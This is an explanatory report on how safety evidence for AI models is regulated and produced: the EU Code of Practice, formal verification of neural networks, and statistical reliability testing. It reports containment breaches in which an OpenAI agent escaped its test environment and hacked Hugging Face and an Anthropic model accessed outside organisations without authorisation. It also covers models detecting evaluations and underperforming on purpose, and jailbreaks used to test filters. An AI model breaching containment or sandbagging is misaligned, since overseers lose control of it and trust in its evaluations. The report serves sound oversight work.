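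Article 55 does not specify how good an evaluation has to be. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, provides more detail. The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed. Providers who do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard would give providers a firmer presumption of compliance.

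A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It then identifies its model's systemic risks, which always include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

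### What the AI Office can demand and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model itself when the provider's documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

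The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the practical rules. Evaluators' access can include the source code, the model's parameters and the ability to change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would trace the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it considers whether they had a contract with any provider in the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

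Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients.

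The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. It asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members contributed questions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that in extreme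 cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but all the enforcement steps made public by the end of November were requests for information.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. For signatories of the Code, the exemption may matter less than it seems, because a serious incident with one model can oblige the provider to revise its report on a similar model that is already on sale. The AI Office therefore has grounds to ask about the laboratory incident.

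Staffing is a more practical limit. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If three people needed 20 working days for each of the four listed risks, the whole unit could evaluate about three models a month, with no time for other work. The Office will have to rely mostly on evidence that providers produce, so the standards for that evidence matter a great deal.

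### The Code's standards of evidence

Suppose a developer claims its chatbot gives no significant help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer tests the model on questions about laboratory work and relies on a learned filter to block dangerous requests. Samwald and colleagues require such evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

*Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. For example, the samples must be large enough, and the test questions must not have been in the training data. Suppose the developer has decided that a score of 70 percent would be unacceptable, and the model scores 60 percent. With 50 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent, so the model could be over the limit. With 1,000 questions, it runs from 57 to 63 percent.

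A test result has *external validity* if it is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can support this by using varied test environments and documenting how they differ from real use. A written exam, for instance, reveals little about how the model responds when a user sends photographs of a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. Evaluation awareness also threatens external validity, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming.

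*Reproducibility* means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The Model Report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can expose a gross flaw but may miss a less common one. For example, a model's score may partly reflect refusals to answer instead of ignorance. If the model refused 30 percent of the questions, five samples would have an 83 percent chance of including a refusal. If it refused 5 percent, the chance would be only 23 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

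The developer must also make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities (*elicitation*). A model that scores low when a tester types each question once may do much better with internet access, more computing time or some extra training. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage and include the tools the model will have in normal use.

The more a safety claim relies on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply that safeguard must be tested. If the unfiltered chatbot cannot answer the laboratory questions, the claim barely depends on the filter, and a modest test is enough. If the chatbot answers them well, the claim depends almost entirely on the filter, so testers have to attack it with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, and with further training meant to remove the model's refusals. They must also consider how likely the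 filter is to become less effective, since attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

Evaluators need expertise in both testing and the risk being tested, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work can indicate. The Code describes 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, evaluators also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal from the finished product does not show what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

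Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A provider can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty. It can also go without them if the model is about as safe as an existing *safe reference model*, or safer. This second exception applies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and it has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The provider must also leave a wide safety margin for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

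The choice of reference model is the weak point. A model can qualify as a reference because it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standards. The developer need only know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Small increases can also add up if a provider compares each model with its predecessor. After ten increases of one percentage point, the latest model scores ten points higher than the first. A reviewer should therefore ask for a comparison with the last model that outside evaluators tested.

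A Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The provider must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, if the model gains abilities or tools, if people start using it in materially different ways, or if the model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or near miss. New research can also require an update, for instance if it shows that models recognise a test the provider relied on. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the provider must normally send an update every six months even if none of these events occurs.

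### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the Code, each provider defines its own *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. The Code itself sets no maximum level of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached. The provider explains why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

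Two providers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same result. Suppose that 20 percent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help. A provider that set its limit at 15 percent must hold the model back, while one that set it at 30 percent can release it. Both may be following the Code if each can justify its limit.

There are good reasons for this flexibility. Engineers can set failure rates for light barriers because they have decades of experience with them, but there is no comparable record for language models that assist terrorists. A fixed threshold would also soon become outdated. If a regulator required a score below 50 percent on a particular test, developers could train their models to do badly on it, and a better test might appear within months. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticizes the present system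 but still says fixed standards may be the "wrong target" for such a fast-moving technology.

The objection is that providers assess their own models and lose money whenever they fail one. Martino Lena adds that many of their seemingly technical decisions are value judgements. In its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it makes the model look more dangerous, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for the same behaviour. Martino Lena proposes a public list of where such judgements arise, so that the AI Office could compare providers. The list would show that two developers had set limits of 15 and 30 percent, but somebody would still have to decide whether 30 percent is too high.

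The Code also does not require a provider to fix its limit before testing. The provider must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. A provider that starts testing earlier could see early results before it settles its limit. The provider must record every later change to the framework, and the AI Office receives the unredacted text, which makes an adjusted limit easier to spot.

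Letting providers propose the criteria is easier to justify than letting them decide alone. Drug companies also propose criteria to the FDA, but they discuss them with the agency early, and the agency judges whether the model is adequate. The AI Office can also challenge a criterion, but possibly only after millions of people have started using the model.

### Duties to disclose and duties to prove in the United States and Britain

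The AI Act's requirements fall between a duty to disclose, under which a developer must publish what it does, and a duty to prove, under which it must show that the result is safe enough. Providers must justify their conclusion about safety to an authority, which can reject it but does not have to approve it in advance.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.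 The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer that publishes and follows a weak framework still complies with the law, although journalists and investors can read the framework and criticise it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring developers to prove safety. It would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

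Neither state's law is secure, because a December 2025 presidential order instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A pending bill, introduced by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September 2026, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

Britain has relied on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers give it access, but Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1. Voluntary tests can produce excellent evidence, but developers can decline them when that evidence would matter most.

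### Tests of evidence that recur across the regimes

Seven expectations about evidence recur across the rules for machines, vehicles, aircraft, medical products and general-purpose models. The rules differ in legal form, and not every regime enforces all seven expectations.

| Test | What a reviewer asks | Physical products | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the claim | Does the evidence concern the harm in question? | The FDA starts from a defined question and context of use | Each evaluation must fit a specific systemic risk |
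| Stated domain | For which users, inputs and conditions is it valid? | EASA expects data that cover the whole operating domain | Providers describe expected uses and how the test differs from them |
| Criterion fixed in advance | Who set the pass mark, and when? | An FDA change plan contains the criterion before the new model exists | Providers set risk tiers and must confirm them before release, but not necessarily before testing |
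| Independence | Could the evaluator afford to report a bad result? | A notified body examines certain machines | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |
| Traceability | Can someone follow the result back to the data, model version and requirement? | EASA expects records of data and settings for each model | Providers document test methods and supply random samples |
| Depth in proportion to reliance | How much of the claim would collapse if this evidence were wrong? | The FDA asks for more rigour when a model decides alone | Tests of a safeguard deepen as the claim depends more on it |
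| Continued validity | What has changed since the test? | Vehicle makers monitor and report after approval | Incidents, new abilities and new research reopen the report |

Strong evidence on one test cannot make up for failure on another. A developer could run a million ordinary questions through the chatbot's filter, under independent supervision and with perfect records, and find no failures. But if none of the questions were attempts to get around the filter, the developer would learn almost nothing about how well the filter withstands an attacker.

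## Mathematical proof about learned components

*Formal verification* of a neural network means stating a property precisely and proving that no input in a defined region violates it. The proof covers every input in that region, including ones nobody thought to test, whereas testers can only try a finite number.

Engineers write the property as an inequality. They choose a region D of inputs and a function f of the network's outputs that is zero or positive exactly when the outputs are acceptable. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input in D for which f is negative), or neither if time runs out. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property given enough time.

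### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the speed of a robot arm from two distance sensors. Their readings, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 (someone is right beside the sensor) to 1 (nobody is in range). The network has two hidden units, called rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace any negative result with zero.

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

speed in metres per second = h₁ − h₂

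The simplest way to verify this network is *interval bound propagation*, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each step. In the region where both readings are at most 0.2, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, so h₁ does too. The sum minus 1 is negative, so h₂ is 0. The speed therefore lies between 0 and 0.4, which proves that the arm never gets a command above 0.5 metres per second when people are close to both sensors.

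The next property to prove is that the speed never exceeds 1.5 for any readings from 0 to 1. The sum of the readings lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. These bounds allow a speed as high as 2 − 0 = 2, so the proof fails, even though the property is true and the actual maximum is 1. The bound is loose because it combines the highest h₁, which occurs when both readings are 1, with the lowest h₂, which occurs only when the readings add up to 1 or less.

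Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and the speed equals the sum, which is at most 1. If the sum is greater than 1, the speed is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1. The best current verifiers combine this kind of splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

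### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or to report "clear of conflict". Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified avionics. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

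*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on various networks, 171 combinations in all. They proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. They proved, for example, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

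One counterexample was an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The other 35 all violated one property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The property had been too strict, which no verifier could have detected. The proofs also covered only the advice. Proving that aircraft following it would avoid collisions would require adding a model of how aircraft move.

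Checking one property across 41 networks took 110 hours of computing time. Larger regions also took longer to check. Around one test point, the proof took 6 seconds for input changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. They showed how to convert any logic problem of a standard type into a network and a property to verify, so a fast method for verifying all networks would also solve all those logic problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but ruling out all counterexamples can take exponentially long in the worst case. Many practical cases are much easier.

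### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported 13 tools and 30 sets. Three of the 2026 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

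The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. That figure flatters it somewhat, because 1,080 problems came from one set about very small text classifiers, all of which it solved. Without that set, its rate was 91 percent. These are some of its results:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
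| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

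A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGG16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of those for vision transformers with about one two-thousandth as many parameters. Difficulty also depends on the network's design and the size of the region, and some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. Researchers choose the problems and often remove the easy ones, so the solve rates cannot predict how a verifier would do on a particular product.

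Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. In another 2026 problem set, one such network classified 83.5 percent of small photographs correctly. A verifier proved that the answer would stay correct for 66.0 percent of the photographs if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were only 57.2 percent and 35.5 percent.

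### Why a camera is harder than a controller

The inputs to ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead and closer than this distance" as a few inequalities. The safety certificates in the table are networks that mark a machine's safe states, and verifiers checked them over the machine's entire bounded range of states.

The person detector has no such description, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) consider complete verification infeasible for images and video, but note that small models with a few sensor inputs do not have the same difficulties.

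Engineers usually prove *local robustness* instead. They take one image in which the detector finds the person and prove that it still does when every pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. The 2026 competition included a simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. In 66 of 72 cases, the winner proved that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the same object.

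Such a proof covers slight camera noise. It doesn't cover a worker taking a step, because that changes many pixels by far more than ε. It also doesn't help with images the detector already gets wrong, since it would only show that the detector makes the same mistake on slightly altered versions of them.

Some researchers describe the region in physical terms instead. One set of competition problems allowed the camera to move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set involved a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers placed a learned image generator in front of the controller, which reduced the inputs to four: the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not apply to a real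 taxiway with a puddle or shadow that the generator cannot produce.

The text classifiers in the table have a similar limitation. They could serve as chatbot filters, but a separate, much larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proofs start from those numbers, so they don't rule out an attacker finding a wording that the larger model places outside the verified region.

### From the proved model to the deployed one

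Verifiers usually model a network using exact real numbers, but computers round. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may change the order between runs, so even the same device can produce slightly different outputs for the same image.

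Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact model and still be wrong about the deployed one. They also built networks that behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier they tested failed on these networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that verifiers that ignore rounding give no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

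These demonstrations involve deliberate manipulation, so they matter most when a manufacturer buys a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust. For an honestly trained network, the more ordinary danger is that a property holds so narrowly that numerical errors could break it. A safety margin reduces this risk. The robot arm's proved maximum speed is 1 metre per second and its limit is 1.5, so numerical errors would have to add half a metre per second to break the property. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, in which engineers can bound the rounding error.

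Developers often change a model before deployment, for instance by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 so that it runs faster. A proof about the original model may not hold for the changed one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the model moves from the development computer to the aircraft. The report came from the second of two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software using machine learning. The projects produced a *W-shaped* development process, in which developers verify the trained model and then verify it again on the hardware that will run it. EASA and Daedalean also analysed whether graphics processors could comply with existing avionics guidance and identified several challenges.

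The verifiers have bugs as well. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. Another tool, Agate, gave 955, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples in these totals. The difference matters greatly for safety because a false proof can hide a hazard, while an invalid counterexample mostly wastes an engineer's time.

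False proofs are also hard to detect. For most problems nobody knows the right answer, so the organisers count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so nobody could tell from the competition whether the additional proofs were correct. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets. Verifiers would be better safeguarded against false proofs if each one output its proof in a form that a simpler, independent program could check. The organisers have made this a long-term goal.

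### Generalisation bounds

Unlike formal verification, which concerns individual inputs, a *generalisation bound* is a theorem about a model's average error. It limits how far the model's real error rate R can exceed the error rate R̂ measured on m examples. R is the probability of an error on a new input from the distribution the model will be used on.

For a single model chosen before the test, the probability that R exceeds R̂ by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). If developers choose among N possible models using the same examples, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

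R ≤ R̂ + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Suppose a developer tests one finished model on 10,000 new images and wants 95 percent confidence, so N = 1 and δ = 0.05. The margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error of 2 percent means a real error of at most 3.2 percent.

The bound becomes useless when the developer applies it to the training data. A network with one million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^(32,000,000) forms, so ln N is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the margin is about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100 percent, the theorem gives no information about the network's error rate. To reduce the margin to one percentage point, the developer would need about 110 billion images. Sharper bounds use more information about the trained network than its number of parameters, but they still require an assumption about how the examples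 relate to real use.

Even the version for a single model is too weak for the person detector, which must miss no more than one entry in a million. A margin that small would require 1.5 trillion test entries, though statistical methods designed for rare failures need far fewer.

The first project between EASA and Daedalean, completed in 2020, examined generalisation in detail. It treated performance guarantees as one input to an aircraft's safety assessment, alongside runtime monitoring and filtering of the network's outputs. Cima and colleagues add two conditions for any such bound. First, developers must strictly control how often they evaluate models on the test set. In the example with 10,000 images, choosing the best of 1,000 models on the same test set nearly doubles the margin, to 2.2 percentage points. Second, the inputs in service must come from the distribution that developers identified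 from the requirements. The project team considers this check essential for guaranteeing performance on new data. If the factory moves its shelves and more workers crouch, the bound no longer applies, however many images the developer used. The reports are not binding on EASA, and Daedalean has a commercial interest in a workable route to approval.

### Using a proof in an application for approval

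A regulator could accept the proof as conclusive that the model in the robot arm's speed controller commands less than 1.5 metres per second for every pair of readings between 0 and 1. Further random tests of the exact model would add nothing on that point. The manufacturer would still have to show that the deployed program matches the verified model and that the verifier is reliable, for example by having a second, independently written verifier repeat the proof. If the verifier times out without finding a counterexample, the property should still count as unproved.

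Other parts of the safety claim need physical evidence. A dirty sensor may report 1 when a worker stands beside it, and the network will then correctly compute a dangerous speed. The arm might not move at the commanded speed, and 1.5 metres per second may be too fast for that work cell. Engineers could enforce a fixed speed limit by adding one line of conventional code after the network, and that code would be easier to check. Proofs about the network are more valuable for properties that link outputs to inputs, as in ACAS Xu.

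For the person detector, a regulator could accept local proofs in place of some tests with camera noise, but only around the images that the verifier covered. The proofs do not estimate how many workers the detector misses, because the proportion of images with a successful proof does not measure how often a worker's entry leads to a successful stop. The manufacturer has to measure that rate on entries that represent the actual factory.

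## Statistical tests and how many are needed

The most direct way to measure how often a detector misses people is to run it on a random sample of entries and count the misses. Interpreting the count is harder, especially when it is zero. A detector that misses one worker in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a miss, so a clean result from 1,000 tests cannot rule out that miss rate.

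### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector misses each entry with probability p, independently of the others. It gets one entry right with probability 1 − p, and n entries in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the miss rate is below p, testers need enough tests that a detector with miss rate p would pass them all with a probability of at most α:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

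To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a small value p, testers need about 3/p tests without a failure, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995.

If the detector misses one entry, testers have to add the probability of exactly one miss, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side. Supporting the same claim then takes about 4,740 tests, or about 6,290 if the detector misses two entries.

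The 95 percent means that a detector at or above the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular detector meets the claim, which also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

Even a good detector that misses only one entry in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, has just a 74 percent chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a miss. If the testers plan 4,740 tests and allow one miss, its chance of passing rises to 92 percent. They have to choose the plan beforehand, because if they begin with 2,995 tests and extend to 4,740 only after seeing a miss, a detector exactly at the claimed limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 percent.

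### Applying the rule to the person detector

The person detector is allowed to miss at most one entry in a million, so its manufacturer needs about 3 million tests without a miss. The generalisation bound requires 1.5 trillion tests because it has to hold for any measured error rate, not just zero. If the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper edge of SIL 2, the detector is allowed to miss at most one entry in 10 million, and the manufacturer needs about 30 million tests without a miss.

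| Dangerous failures per hour | Misses allowed | Clean tests at 95 percent confidence | Normal operation in one cell | In 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 34 years | 4 months |
| below 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| below 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |

The times do not depend on the number of entries per hour. A busier cell supplies more tests per hour, but its detector has to meet a stricter limit per entry, and the two effects cancel out.

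Like the earlier table of safety integrity levels, these figures assume that hourly limits for random hardware failures can apply to missed detections. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) reports that aviation has also used such targets only for hardware, although he expects authorities to require them for learned components as well. The limits are also averages, so a system could meet them even if every miss involved the one worker who wears a fire suit.

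### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

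Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from a real program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Having several separately written versions vote on each answer does not solve the problem either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But the real rate of joint failures might be one in 100,000 hours, and a year of testing would most likely reveal none. Testers who assumed independence would then estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed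 together much more often than independence would predict.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. The person detector is closer to this exception than a flight controller. At a tenth of a second per recorded entry, a computer could replay 3 million entries in three and a half days. But the manufacturer would still have to collect 3 million different entries and establish what really happened in each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once testers can run huge numbers of tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the method of judging each answer are trustworthy.

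*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) shows that, for an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50 percent. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives its next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target.

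Relaxing the target is hard to justify, because even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability can be demonstrated, because the amount of feasible testing varies from one system to another. They reject a common reading of their work, that nobody can demonstrate a probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

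*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show only that they are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), agrees if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

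### Starting from earlier evidence

Other evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. In *Bayesian* statistics, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates based on that evidence, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the assessor's conclusion.

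*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by asking the assessor for only a few statements that evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal g". The assessor then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to tests that include failures. After n clean tests, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities: the failure rate is exactly g, or it is only just above the claimed limit p. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence in the goal, then

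confidence = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

The formula is easier to follow as odds. Suppose the person detector's designers aimed for one miss in 100 million entries, a hundred times better than the limit, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that they succeeded, which is odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, requires tests that improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. Each clean test improves them by a factor of (1 − g)/(1 − p), so about 755,000 clean tests are enough. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs 2.97 million, almost the same as under the zero-failure rule, and one who starts at 10 percent needs 5.2 million. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars, which would need 69 million miles with a strong initial belief and 476 million with a weak one, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

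The 90 percent confidence replaces more than 2 million tests, so a reviewer should examine it as closely as they would examine those tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Justifying that much confidence in a learned detector alone seems harder. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before testing. No number of failure-free tests can support a claim stricter than the design goal g, because the assessor has stated no prior belief about anything better than g.

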